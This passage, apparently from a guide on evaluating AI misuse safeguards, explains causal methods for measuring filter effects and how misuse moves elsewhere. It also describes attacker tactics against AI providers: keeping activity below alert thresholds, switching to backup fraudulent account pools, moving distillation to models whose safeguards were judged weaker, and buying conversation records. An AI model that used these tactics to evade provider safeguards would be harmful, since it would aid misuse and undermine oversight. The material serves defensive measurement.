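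Suppose a filter has a strict and a lax setting, and the provider picks one for each period. In a causal diagram of two periods, an arrow runs from the first setting to attack pressure in the second period, because attackers whom the strict filter blocked come back with more accounts and better methods. Arrows run from attack pressure to the second setting, because the provider reacts to attacks, and to second-period misuse. Another arrow runs from the second setting to second-period misuse.

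Pressure is therefore a confounder, because it affects both the second setting and misuse, and it is also affected by the first setting. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) calls this treatment-confounder feedback.

In the example used throughout this section, second-period misuse under the lax setting is 100 episodes when pressure is high and 20 when it is low. The strict setting halves either number. In the second period, the provider is strict with probability 0.8 when pressure is high and 0.2 when it is low. Pressure is high with probability 0.7 after a strict first period and 0.3 after a lax one. The provider chose the first setting by coin toss, so pressure is high half the time overall. The evaluator has records of 1,000 such pairs of periods from many regional services:

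| First setting | Pressure in period two | Second setting | Pairs | Misuse in period two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | High | Strict | 280 | 50 |
| Strict | High | Lax | 70 | 100 |
| Strict | Low | Strict | 30 | 10 |
| Strict | Low | Lax | 120 | 20 |
| Lax | High | Strict | 120 | 50 |
| Lax | High | Lax | 30 | 100 |
| Lax | Low | Strict | 70 | 10 |
| Lax | Low | Lax | 280 | 20 |

The simplest analysis compares all strict second periods with all lax ones. Pressure was high in 80% of the strict periods and 20% of the lax ones, so the averages are

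strict: 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42

lax: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 36

Strictness looks harmful because the provider was mostly strict when attacks were heavy. Comparing strict and lax periods at the same pressure, then averaging the two levels equally, removes this error:

strict: 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 10 = 30

lax: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60

This is the true effect of the second-period setting. But a provider deciding whether to be strict all the time needs to compare always strict with never strict, and the first setting changes how often pressure is high:

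always strict: 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 = 38

never strict: 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44

Permanent strictness reduces second-period misuse by only 14%, although the strict setting halves misuse at any given pressure, because early strictness raised the pressure.

### Why controlling for pressure is not enough

An evaluator might hope to get the last comparison from an ordinary regression that includes both settings and controls for pressure. Fitted to the 1,000 pairs, with each variable equal to 1 or 0, it gives

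misuse = 24 + 60 × high pressure − 30 × strict now + 0 × strict before

The coefficient of −30 for the second setting is correct. The coefficient of zero for the first setting is also correct in a narrow sense, because the first setting has no further effect on misuse once pressure and the second setting are fixed. But early strictness did harm only by raising pressure, which the regression holds constant. Adding the two coefficients therefore leaves out that harm and gives −30 for always strict against never strict, when the true difference is −6.

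Leaving pressure out of the regression makes the estimate worse. The 310 pairs that were strict in both periods average 46 episodes and the 310 that were lax in both average 28, so permanent strictness seems to add 18 episodes. The evaluator has to control for pressure to correct for the provider's reactions, but must not control for it when counting the attackers' reactions. A single regression of this kind can't do both, however much data there is.

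Controlling for pressure can also produce an estimated effect where none exists. Suppose a skilled group is active half the time, unknown to the provider. After a strict first period, pressure is high with probability 0.9 if the group is active and 0.5 if it isn't. After a lax one, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1. The averages are 0.7 and 0.3, as before. Among high-pressure periods, the group is then active in 64% of those that followed a strict period and 83% of those that followed a lax one, because high pressure is rare after a lax period unless the group is active. If the group adds 20 episodes whatever the pressure and setting, the regression will wrongly estimate that early strictness prevents about four episodes. The same happens among low-pressure periods.

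*Causal Inference* describes a hypothetical trial of 32,000 people with HIV in which the treatment has no effect. Comparing people treated twice with people never treated gives a difference of −13.3 on a health score. The difference is still −8 among people with the same level of immune-cell count, the only confounder.

### The g-formula

The epidemiologist James Robins published a solution in 1986. His g-formula calculates what would have happened if every unit had followed a chosen sequence of settings. For two periods, it is

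average misuse under settings (a₀, a₁) = Σ (average misuse after a₀, pressure l and a₁) × P(pressure l after a₀)

where the sum runs over the levels of pressure. For always strict, the evaluator:

1. takes the 500 pairs with a strict first period and finds how often high pressure followed (350 of 500, or 0.7)
2. finds average misuse at each pressure level among those that were strict again (50 and 10)
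3. weights these averages by the shares from step one (0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 = 38)

The same steps give 44 for the "never strict" strategy. Ordinary adjustment goes wrong at step three because it gives both strategies the overall 50–50 mix of high and low pressure. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) gives an example in which this error hides the effect entirely. In an invented group of 15,000 people, the risk of a bad outcome is 66% for people never exposed and 48% for people always exposed. Ordinary adjustment gives 59% for both, while the g-formula recovers the correct figures.

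The formula works for any sequence of settings. The last column in this table adds first-period misuse, on the assumption that pressure was high in half of the first periods too and that strictness also halved misuse then:

| Settings | Misuse in period two | Misuse in both periods |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, strict | 38 | 68 |
| Strict, lax | 76 | 106 |
| Lax, strict | 22 | 82 |
| Lax, lax | 44 | 104 |

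Keeping the safeguard strict throughout reduces misuse by 35% over both periods, much more than the 14% reduction for the second period alone. Tightening the safeguard and then relaxing it is slightly worse than never tightening it, because the provider provokes the attackers and then removes the protection.

An evaluator can also assess rules that react to events, such as one that starts lax and becomes strict only if pressure is high. Under this rule, second-period misuse would be 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 20 = 29 episodes. After a lax first period, being strict in the second regardless of pressure prevents 22 episodes. The reactive rule prevents 15 of those, and honest users face the strict filter in only 30% of second periods.

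With a dozen periods and several measures of pressure, most combinations of values never occur in the data. The evaluator then has to fit one model of how pressure depends on past settings and another of how misuse depends on pressure and settings, and use them to simulate each strategy. A mistake in either model affects the result.

### Inverse probability weights and marginal structural models

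The second solution, from *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernán and Brumback, 2000), models how the treatment was chosen, so it doesn't require a model of how attackers respond. Each unit is weighted by one divided by the probability of the settings it received, given what came before. Units for which the provider chose unlikely settings therefore count for more, which makes up for their scarcity.

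In the example, the first setting has probability 0.5 and the second has probability 0.8 or 0.2. For the pairs that kept the same setting throughout:

| Settings | Pressure | Pairs | Probability | Weight | Weighted pairs | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, strict | High | 280 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 2.5 | 700 | 50 |
| Strict, strict | Low | 30 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 10 | 300 | 10 |
| Lax, lax | High | 30 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 10 | 300 | 100 |
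| Lax, lax | Low | 280 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 2.5 | 700 | 20 |

The weighted averages are again 38 and 44. In the weighted data, the provider's second setting no longer depends on pressure, so a plain comparison is enough. The weighted data also keep the link from the first setting to pressure (700 against 300), which the regression removed.

A marginal structural model is an equation for the average outcome under each sequence of settings. Fitted to the weighted data, it is here

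misuse = 44 + 32 × strict before − 22 × strict now − 16 × strict in both

With two periods, this only restates the four averages. With twelve monthly decisions there are 4,096 possible sequences, so the evaluator needs a simpler equation. A common choice makes the outcome depend only on the number of strict periods. That would work poorly for this filter, because it predicts 45 episodes for any sequence with one strict period, when the true figure is 22 or 76 depending on which period was strict. Shinozaki and Suzuki stress that this error is separate from getting the weights wrong, and that correcting one doesn't correct the other.

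Weights multiply over time, so three decisions in a row, each with probability 0.2, give a weight of 125. A few such cases can dominate the result. Robins and colleagues recommend stabilised weights, which replace the 1 in the numerator with the probability of the same settings given only earlier settings. In the example, stabilised weights run from about 0.5 to 3.1 rather than from 2.5 to 10. *Causal Inference* advises calculating the g-formula estimate as well as the weighted one, because a large gap between them means that at least one of the models is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, since a hidden cause of both strictness and misuse can bias both methods in the same way.

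A third method, g-estimation, models the effect of each decision separately. That effect depends on what the provider does next. In the example, a strict first period adds 32 episodes to the second if the provider then becomes lax and 16 if it stays strict. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested the method on AI agents handling customer requests in a simulated shop. A second model reviewed each proposed action with probability one half. From 2,280 such runs, they estimated the gain from nine review policies, such as reviewing only requests for order details, and then tried each policy directly in 456 new runs. Both the g-estimates and the direct trials showed gains for all nine policies, and for eight of them the direct estimate fell within the g-estimate's 95% interval. This is encouraging, but they knew the probability of every review because they had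 set it, whereas a provider's evaluator has to reconstruct those probabilities from records.

### What the records must contain

These methods require the provider to have recorded its reasons for each change and to have had some chance of choosing either setting at every level of attack pressure. They also require that no hidden cause influence both the setting and later misuse. A provider's ordinary practice may not meet these conditions.

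Secret threat intelligence breaks the first and third conditions. Suppose the provider gets a private warning of a serious campaign in half of the high-pressure periods. Under the lax setting, a high-pressure period would average 140 episodes with a campaign and 60 without, so the overall average is still 100. The provider is strict in 95% of periods with a warning and 65% of those without, which still averages 80%. An evaluator who can't see the warnings finds an average of 54 episodes in strict high-pressure periods and 70 in lax ones, so the strict setting seems to reduce misuse by 23% when it actually halves it.

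The evaluator doesn't need to read the intelligence if the log records that each warning existed and how serious it was, including the warnings staff decided to ignore. The log should also record the setting that was running, rather than the one that was ordered. According to *Causal Inference*, even random errors in the record of past treatment can make a useless treatment seem to have an effect.

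If an automatic rule always tightens the filter when pressure is high, nothing hidden influences the choice, but the provider is never lax under high pressure. The data therefore can't show what a lax filter would have let through at those times. Software may still return a misleading estimate. In the example, the only remaining pairs that were lax throughout had low pressure and 20 episodes, so never being strict seems to produce 20 episodes rather than 44, and permanent strictness seems to nearly double misuse. Robins and colleagues say that researchers shouldn't use marginal structural models in such cases.

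Some comparisons are still possible under an automatic rule, because the second condition applies only to the strategies under study. If the provider was sometimes strict at low pressure, the evaluator can still compare the always-strict strategy with the current rule. Robins and colleagues also note that g-estimation remains possible. It would use data from the low-pressure periods, where the strict setting prevents 10 of 20 episodes, and rely on an assumption about the setting's effect in the other periods. Assuming that strictness halves misuse in every period gives the correct estimate of 44 for the never-strict strategy, but assuming that it always prevents 10 episodes gives 32 and makes the always-strict strategy look harmful.

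The data alone cannot rule out a hidden cause, but an evaluator can calculate how strong one would have to be to change the conclusion. *Sensitivity Analysis for Marginal Structural Models* (2022) does this by letting the true weights differ from the estimated ones by up to a factor γ. In a simplified version for the example, γ = 1.2 puts misuse between 36 and 40 episodes for always strict and between 40 and 49 for never strict. The ranges meet at 40, so a hidden cause that shifted the weights by 20% could explain the whole six-episode advantage. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) extends a related measure, the E-value, to treatments that change over time.

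*Time-smoothed inverse probability weighted estimation of effects of generalized time-varying treatment strategies* (2025) points out that the number of conditions grows with the time between the first treatment and the outcome. To estimate misuse after a year of monthly decisions, the evaluator has to know the reasons for all twelve decisions. Attackers also have to keep responding in the same way. The 0.7 in the example comes from attackers who faced a mixture of settings, and by Lucas's argument they might behave differently if they expected the safeguard to stay strict permanently.

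Many providers run a single global service, so they have one long history instead of 1,000 short regional ones. *Exhaustive adjustment-set selection and causal effects for distribution-valued outcomes* (2026) describes a framework for this situation, which researchers have applied to airstrikes in Iraq. The framework treats successive periods in one region as the repeated observations and allows strikes in one place to affect others, but it depends on a correct model of how commanders chose where and when to strike. It can estimate the effect of a shift in the probability of treatment, rather than the difference between always treating and never treating. A provider could use it to estimate the effect of being strict in 90% of high-pressure periods rather than 80%, which in the example would reduce second-period misuse from 39 to 36.5. This estimate answers a narrower question, but it relies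 much less on decisions that the provider hardly ever made.

### Comparisons around an alert threshold

When an automatic rule makes the weighting method unusable, a method that economists call regression discontinuity can work instead. Suppose the filter tightens whenever a service has more than 500 alerts in a day. Days with 495 alerts should be much like days with 505, except that the filter is strict only on the days with 505. The difference in misuse between them therefore estimates the effect of the stricter filter. The method requires that nothing else, such as the number of staff on duty, changes at 500 alerts.

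Staff sometimes override a rule. If crossing the threshold raises the share of strict days from 30% to 90%, and misuse falls from 80 episodes to 62, the effect of strictness is

(62 − 80) / (0.9 − 0.3) = −30

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used this version of the method on 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook scored each comment for violence and incitement, hid those above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one. People whose comments scored just high enough for deletion later broke the rules less than people whose comments scored just below, and the difference persisted in follow-ups of up to four weeks. Hiding comments had no significant effect. However, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured rule-breaking by the number of later comments that Facebook hid or deleted, so people who had learned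 to phrase threats less recognisably would be counted as breaking the rules less.

Skilled attackers may learn that 500 alerts trigger the strict setting and keep their activity just below that threshold. Suppose the strict setting reduces misuse at the threshold from 60 episodes to 45, but these attackers raise misuse on days just below it to 75. The estimated effect is then −30, when the true effect is −15. An unusually large number of days with slightly fewer than 500 alerts is a warning sign. Changing the threshold at random and in secret would help, and would make the method a form of randomised strictness.

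Even without such manipulation, the result applies only to days near 500 alerts, and a service may cross that threshold only a few times a year. But comparing the same days can also show how attackers react. If pressure is higher a month after days with 505 alerts than after days with 495, the stricter safeguard probably raised it.

### Updates that follow an engineering schedule

Some changes in a filter's strictness are unrelated to attacks. For example, a provider may release filter updates in the first week of each month because its engineers release all updates then. The planned date can then serve as an instrument, something that changes the treatment but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. *Causal Inference* lists three conditions for an instrument. Here, the schedule must affect the filter's strictness, affect misuse only through strictness, and share no causes with misuse. An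 analyst can confirm only the first condition from data.

The calculation is the same as at a threshold. If the share of services on the strict setting rises from 40% to 80% after planned updates, and misuse falls by 8 episodes, the effect of strictness is −8 / 0.4 = −20 episodes. To interpret this as the average effect for all services, the evaluator must also assume strictness works about equally well on services whose setting didn't follow the schedule.

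The second condition fails if the same release includes a new model that makes misuse easier. If the model adds 4 episodes, misuse falls by only 4 and the estimate shrinks to −10. The error is worse when the schedule has little influence on strictness. If the update raised the strict share by only 10 percentage points, strictness would prevent 2 episodes, the model would add 4, and the estimate would be +2 / 0.1 = +20. Such weak instruments also give very imprecise estimates. In an example from *Causal Inference*, people born in American states with expensive cigarettes were 6 percentage points more likely to quit smoking. The estimated effect of quitting was a weight gain of 2.4 kg, with a 95% interval from a loss of 36.5 kg to a gain of 41.3 kg.

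The third condition fails if engineers bring a release forward during an attack, so the evaluator should use the planned date rather than the actual one. Attackers can also easily learn a regular schedule, and if they rush to attack before each update, the filter's effect will look larger than it is, as happens when identity checks are announced in advance.

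## Count the misuse that moves elsewhere

An evaluator can measure exactly how much misuse a safeguard prevents on one service and still not know how much it prevents in total, because attackers who give up on that service may carry on somewhere else. In month four of the filter example, the filter prevents 400 episodes. If 30% of those episodes take place on another service instead, then

net effect = −400 + 0.3 × 400 = −280

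Misuse on the filtered service is 40% lower than it would have been, but the net reduction is only 28% of the original 1,000.

### Where displaced misuse shows up

*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for American police, lists five things offenders can change when a measure hinders them: the time, place, target, method, or kind of crime. For an AI service, it's more practical to sort displacement by where it appears in the provider's records.

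| Form | What the attacker does | Where the provider would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Carries on from a new or borrowed account | In the service's total |
| Tactic | Rewords requests, or turns to another kind of misuse | In the total, if the detector or audit recognises it |
| Time | Acts before the safeguard starts, or waits | In another month's total |
| Service | Uses another company's model, or one on their own machine | Nowhere |

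The 400 comes from comparing all successful episodes on the service with and without the filter, so it already accounts for episodes by attackers who came back under new accounts. Adding those episodes back would count them twice. An estimate that covers only the accounts that faced the filter does need them added back. If an attacker postpones an episode from month four to month five, the filter looks better in month four and worse in month five, but its cumulative effect doesn't change. Episodes that move to another service always have to be added, and they are the hardest to observe.

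Crime can also fall in places or at times that a measure didn't cover, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. According to Guerette, offenders may overestimate how far the measure reaches, or they may decide that offending is no longer worth the effort. Similarly, a fraud team that loses its accounts on one AI service might stop using a second service that hasn't changed its safeguards. If that prevented 50 episodes on the second service, the net effect in month four would be −400 + 120 − 50 = −330.

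Displaced misuse can also be more or less harmful than the misuse it replaces. Guerette calls displacement benign when the new crimes do less harm and malign when they do more. An attacker who moves to a weaker model may produce less effective malware, but anyone who could warn the victims may no longer see what the attacker is doing.

### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity*, introduced a standard measure of how much crime moves. It requires counts from before and after the measure in three areas: the area with the measure (R), a nearby area where crime might go (D), and a control area that neither the measure nor the displaced crime should affect (C). With b for before and a for after, Guerette gives the formula as

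WDQ = (D_a / C_a − D_b / C_b) / (R_a / C_a − R_b / C_b)

Suppose misuse on the filtered service falls from 1,000 episodes to 600, misuse on a similar service rises from 500 to 620, and a control service stays at 2,000. Then

WDQ = (0.31 − 0.25) / (0.30 − 0.50) = 0.06 / −0.20 = −0.3

A quotient between 0 and −1 means that displacement cancelled part of the reduction, and one below −1 means that it cancelled more than all of it. A positive quotient indicates diffusion. The quotient has no useful meaning if misuse on the filtered service didn't fall, because there is then no reduction for displacement to cancel. A companion formula gives the total net effect in episodes prevented:

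(R_b × C_a / C_b − R_a) + (D_b × C_a / C_b − D_a) = 400 − 120 = 280

Guerette applies both formulas to a police project in Lancashire, England. Crime fell from 207 to 110 in the target area and from 178 to 157 nearby, while it rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The total net effect was about 131 crimes prevented, including some through diffusion to the nearby area. The guide prints a quotient of 0.41, but the counts give 0.26.

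The choice of areas can matter more than the arithmetic. If half of the 120 displaced episodes in the AI example had gone to the control service, the quotient would have been about −0.10, and the evaluator would have found a third of the true displacement. If all 120 had gone to a service with 50,000 episodes a month, chance variation would have hidden them, since a count of that size typically varies by more than 220. It's therefore better to look for displacement on several services of moderate size. Guerette warns that displacement may emerge gradually, so it's also better to look more than once.

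### Deepfake forums after a new law and a shutdown

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) looked for displacement in a common form of AI misuse, the creation of fake sexual images of real people. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for fake sexual images, closed. It announced that a critical service provider had cut it off.

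The study also covers 4chan, where users post anonymously, and two sites that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro call Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. For each deepfake section, they built a synthetic control from other pornographic sections of the same site. They fitted it to weekly data from November 2024 onwards and tracked the gap between the section and its control for 23 weeks after the House vote. "New contributors" are people who had not posted in the previous two months.

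| Section | Weekly outcome | Average gap | Placebo rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
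| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

Five of the seven outcomes ranked first in placebo tests that used other sections of the same site. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the shutdown moved deepfake activity between sites rather than suppressing it.

The rise on Website A began too early to fit this explanation neatly. Activity started to pull away from the synthetic control in mid-March, and the gap was clear by mid-April, before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the analysis with a start date of 16 March, a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. The average gaps hardly changed (763 posts and 103 contributors), but the ratio of the misfit after the start date to the misfit before it rose about eightfold, so March is a much better starting date than the vote. Users may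 have anticipated the American law or reacted to the British one, and the study can't establish which. Something unrelated, such as better image generators, could also have started the rise. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro argue that the main effect is robust because the gap persisted after April, but a rise that began in March for another reason and continued would have left the same gap.

The 4chan result has different problems. With only ten sections, the lowest possible p-value was 0.10, which is why the paper marks the result as significant. The site was also offline from 14 to 25 April, so its recovery overlaps with any response to the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts from the board and found that 86% asked for fake sexual images of someone, often a classmate, colleague or partner. The board is therefore a reasonable measure of demand, though they don't give separate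 figures for the months before and after the vote.

On Website B, users choose their own tags, and the site had only recently introduced "AI-generated". If people moved their posts from "Celebrities" to the new tag, the first count would fall and the second would rise, even with no additional images. The paper acknowledges that changes in tagging could explain the results.

The design also can't separate the effect of the law from that of the shutdown, because they came a week apart and affected the same people. The two may have worked in opposite directions. If the law had deterred 300 posts a week on Website A while the closure of MrDeepfakes added 1,037, the estimate would still be 737.

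The study also doesn't give a net effect, because it doesn't measure how much activity ended with MrDeepfakes. Its figures suggest that displacement explains only part of the rise. MrDeepfakes collected 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors over about seven years, an average of 134 posts a week. Weekly posts on Website A alone rose by 737, and the site gained about 2,560 extra new contributors over the 23 weeks. Most of the growth must have come from elsewhere, unless MrDeepfakes was far busier at the end or people who had only watched there began to post. The study is good evidence that the two events together didn't stop deepfake activity on these sites, but weak evidence that they increased it.

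### Burglaries, hijackings and age checks

Evaluations of ordinary crime prevention are more encouraging. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and lighting. The evaluations included more than 570 checks for displacement or diffusion. According to Guerette's guide, 26% of the checks found displacement and 27% found diffusion. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, displacement was on average smaller than the reduction in crime in the target area. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a later review of 43 studies, found that displacement was also uncommon when measures covered larger areas.

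The 26% is the share of checks that found any displacement, whatever its size, so an evaluator can't use it as the share of misuse that moves. It is also probably too low, because Guerette and Bowers included many weakly designed studies, and Guerette notes that displacement can be undetectable when offenders move to another jurisdiction or turn to crimes that people rarely report. An AI provider always faces this detection problem when misuse moves to another company's model.

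Displacement may have been complete in the case of airport security. Airports in the United States and elsewhere began to install metal detectors in January 1973. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, show that hijackings fell steeply over the next three years while kidnappings and other hostage-taking rose. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analysed quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that terrorists substituted some kinds of attack for others. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports that Enders put the substitution at one for one.

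CrimeSolutions, a US government database of programme evaluations, describes a pooled analysis of five studies with a similar result. Tighter airport security led to about 6 fewer hijackings per period and about 7 more attacks of other kinds, with no significant change in the two combined. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so the five aren't fully independent, and a non-significant result doesn't prove that the net effect was zero. Simply counting attacks may also overstate the detectors' benefit, because kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings, as Bandyopadhyay and Sandler point out.

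In the third case, American states began in January 2023 to require pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, compared Google searches in these states with synthetic controls made from states without such a law. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied were 51% lower. Searches for the largest site that didn't comply were 48.1% higher, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, were 23.6% higher. Lang and colleagues think total consumption probably fell.

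The share of the lost activity that moved depends on how many searches each site started with. If each had 100, the first lost 51 and the second gained 48, so 94% of the loss reappeared. If the second site started with only 50, it gained 24, or 47% of the loss. Google reports relative interest instead of counts, and the preprint *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025) acknowledges that this can obscure the true size of a change. People who use a VPN may also appear to be searching from another state, which makes them look like people who stopped searching.

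Another difficulty is that a site that "complied" may have blocked a whole state instead of checking ages. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) notes that Pornhub's owner introduced age checks in Louisiana but blocked its sites in more than twenty other states. If Pornhub is the compliant site in the study, as seems likely, the 51% mostly measures the effect of closing a site to a whole state, which is much more restrictive than an age check.

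### Why some misuse moves and some stops

These results differ partly because switching was easier in some cases than in others. Guerette explains displacement by the offender's motivation, their familiarity with other places and methods, and the opportunities nearby. A casual shoplifter won't cross town to steal from an unfamiliar shop. A group that hijacks planes is determined and organised, and Bandyopadhyay and Sandler note that other kinds of hostage-taking offer the same ransom, release of prisoners and publicity. People who visit a pornography site or share deepfakes can find a close substitute in seconds.

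A small model shows how strongly the cost of switching can affect the result. Suppose an attacker who gains v dollars from an episode on the filtered service would gain 0.8v on another one, and that moving costs c dollars per episode. The attacker moves if

0.8v > c

Suppose also that v is spread evenly between $0 and $100 across the 400 episodes the filter prevents. If moving costs $56, the attacker moves only when v is above $70, so 30% of the episodes move and the net effect is −280, as before. If moving costs $8, the attacker moves whenever v is above $10, so 90% of the episodes move and the net effect is −40. The provider's own data would look the same in both cases, because the filter blocks the same amount.

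In the model, the attackers who move elsewhere instead of giving up are those with the most to gain, so the displaced episodes may well be worse than average for the victims.

### Distillation networks

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, attracts organised groups that have a strong motive and can switch easily. In the three campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026, the networks replaced each banned account with a new one, and MiniMax redirected much of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day.

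In September, Anthropic described a larger campaign, which it attributed to operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. It counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. The operators had two main pools of fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned the first, of nearly 5,000 accounts, they quickly shifted their traffic to the second. Tracking only the banned accounts would have shown misuse falling to zero, even though misuse across the whole campaign might have dipped only briefly. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together.

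Another Chinese company, Zhipu, first tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up because Fable's safeguards made the results worse. Its employees then switched to Opus 4.6, another Claude model, and to another American company's leading model. Anthropic says they chose these models because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. Zhipu used the other company's model to solve hacking problems and Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers.

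An evaluator who counted only Fable traffic would call these safeguards a complete success. Counting traffic on all of Anthropic's models would include the grading but miss most of the copying, which had moved to a company whose records Anthropic doesn't hold. Misuse of that company's models would have risen because of a safeguard at Anthropic. If the company had launched a filter in the same month, a before-and-after comparison would have understated the filter's effect.

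A company can get a model's outputs without having an account. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. If bans make direct access more expensive, more companies may do the same, and their activity would look like that of ordinary customers.

These reports come from a company with a commercial interest in stopping distillation. They are evidence that a few large, well-funded groups can switch accounts, models and providers quickly, but a lone fraudster may find this much harder.

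### When an open-weight model is a good enough substitute

Attackers whom a closed service turns away have an obvious alternative in open-weight models, which anybody can download and run beyond the reach of bans and filter updates. How good a substitute these models are depends on how far they trail closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), put the best open-weight model about three months behind on 3 December 2026. Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), found a gap about twice as long for hacking skills.

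As a rough rule, an open-weight model can probably now do any task that closed models could do seven months ago, so an attacker who switches to one loses little in quality. Open-weight models have long been able to write convincing scam messages, so a filter against such messages on one closed service may have a large period effect and a small net effect. If only the newest closed models can do a hacking task, the attacker has to find another closed service, get past the filter, or wait for an open-weight model that can do it.

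A filter on new capabilities will therefore probably have a smaller net effect once open-weight models catch up, even if it works as well as ever. Suppose a filter prevents 400 episodes a month for a year. In the first six months, 30% of them move elsewhere. In the last six, after a good open-weight model appears, 90% do. The provider records 4,800 episodes prevented, but the net figure is 6 × 280 + 6 × 40 = 1,920, with seven-eighths of that in the first half of the year.

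Both estimates of the gap are averages over benchmarks, so the gap may be larger or smaller for a particular kind of misuse. Attackers who move to an open-weight model also face practical obstacles. A large model needs expensive hardware, though attackers can rent access to one from a hosting company, and a beginner may not know how to set one up. Distillers want the answers of the best model available, so an open-weight model that trails by several months is a poor substitute. That may be why Zhipu went to another closed model when it gave up on Fable.

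### What a provider can see, and how to bound the rest

A single provider can see when an attacker switches between its models, returns after a pause, or opens a replacement account that it can link to the old one. It occasionally learns about activity elsewhere, as when Zhipu had Claude grade the answers of a competitor's model, but it can't count what its former users do on other services.

Other closed services could supply part of that count. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and some of these partners helped it attribute the distillation campaigns because they had seen the same groups. To measure displacement, each provider would also need to report at least its monthly number of successful episodes, for the same months and under the same definition. That is enough to calculate the displacement quotient. A trusted third party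 could also match coded identifiers to count the operators who left one service and appeared on another. The evaluator should record when companies share indicators, because a partner that uses them to ban the newcomers reduces the displacement the evaluator is measuring.

Reports from victims cover all services, including models that attackers run on their own machines, so they include displaced misuse. But they are usually too imprecise to show the effect of one filter. If police receive 100,000 fraud reports a month, the total varies by about 316 through chance alone, which is larger than the net effect of −280.

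When some misuse can't be counted, the evaluator can report a range. Suppose partner companies find that 80 of the 400 episodes prevented in month four moved to their services, and investigators have good evidence that the attackers behind another 60 stopped. Nobody knows what happened to the other 260. The net effect is then between −400 + 80 = −320, if none of those 260 moved, and −400 + 80 + 260 = −60, if all of them did.

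Knowing what attackers could do elsewhere can narrow the range. Suppose 100 of the 260 involved tasks that no open-weight model can do, and that the partners include every closed service that can do them and would have detected those 100. Then none of the 100 can have succeeded elsewhere, so the net effect is between −320 and −160. The provider can check which tasks are beyond open-weight models by having a red team try them on the best ones, and should repeat the test whenever a better model comes out.

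The range assumes that each prevented episode leads to at most one elsewhere, which is false if an attacker who moves to an unrestricted model becomes more productive there. It also assumes that there is no diffusion, because diffusion would take the net effect beyond −320. A range can still be enough for a decision. If the provider considers the filter's burden on honest users acceptable as long as the filter prevents at least 100 episodes a month in total, a range of −320 to −160 justifies keeping it, but a range of −320 to −60 is inconclusive.

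## Use repeated adversarial testing where harm is too rare to count

The methods so far all depend on counting misuse, but the worst kinds are too rare to count. A provider may never have seen anyone use its model to make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid, but that is weaker evidence for its safeguards than it seems.

Suppose a service has had no severe event in 24 months. If such events happen independently at an average rate of λ a month, the chance of seeing none in that time is e^(−24λ). This chance falls to 5% when λ is about 3/24 = 0.125, or one event every eight months, so the record rules out only higher rates at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate of one event every five years, the provider would need 15 years without one. If the provider notices only half of all severe events, 24 months with none noticed is compatible with a rate of one every four months.

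Estimating a safeguard's effect from such records is even harder. Suppose three severe events happened in the 24 months before a filter's launch and none in the 24 months after. If the filter had no effect, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all three came before the launch.

### What a red team can measure

A provider can learn how strong its safeguards are without waiting for severe events. It can pay a red team to attack them and record how much time, money or skill it takes to get past them. The red team can do this before the model's release and again whenever the safeguards or the known attacks change.

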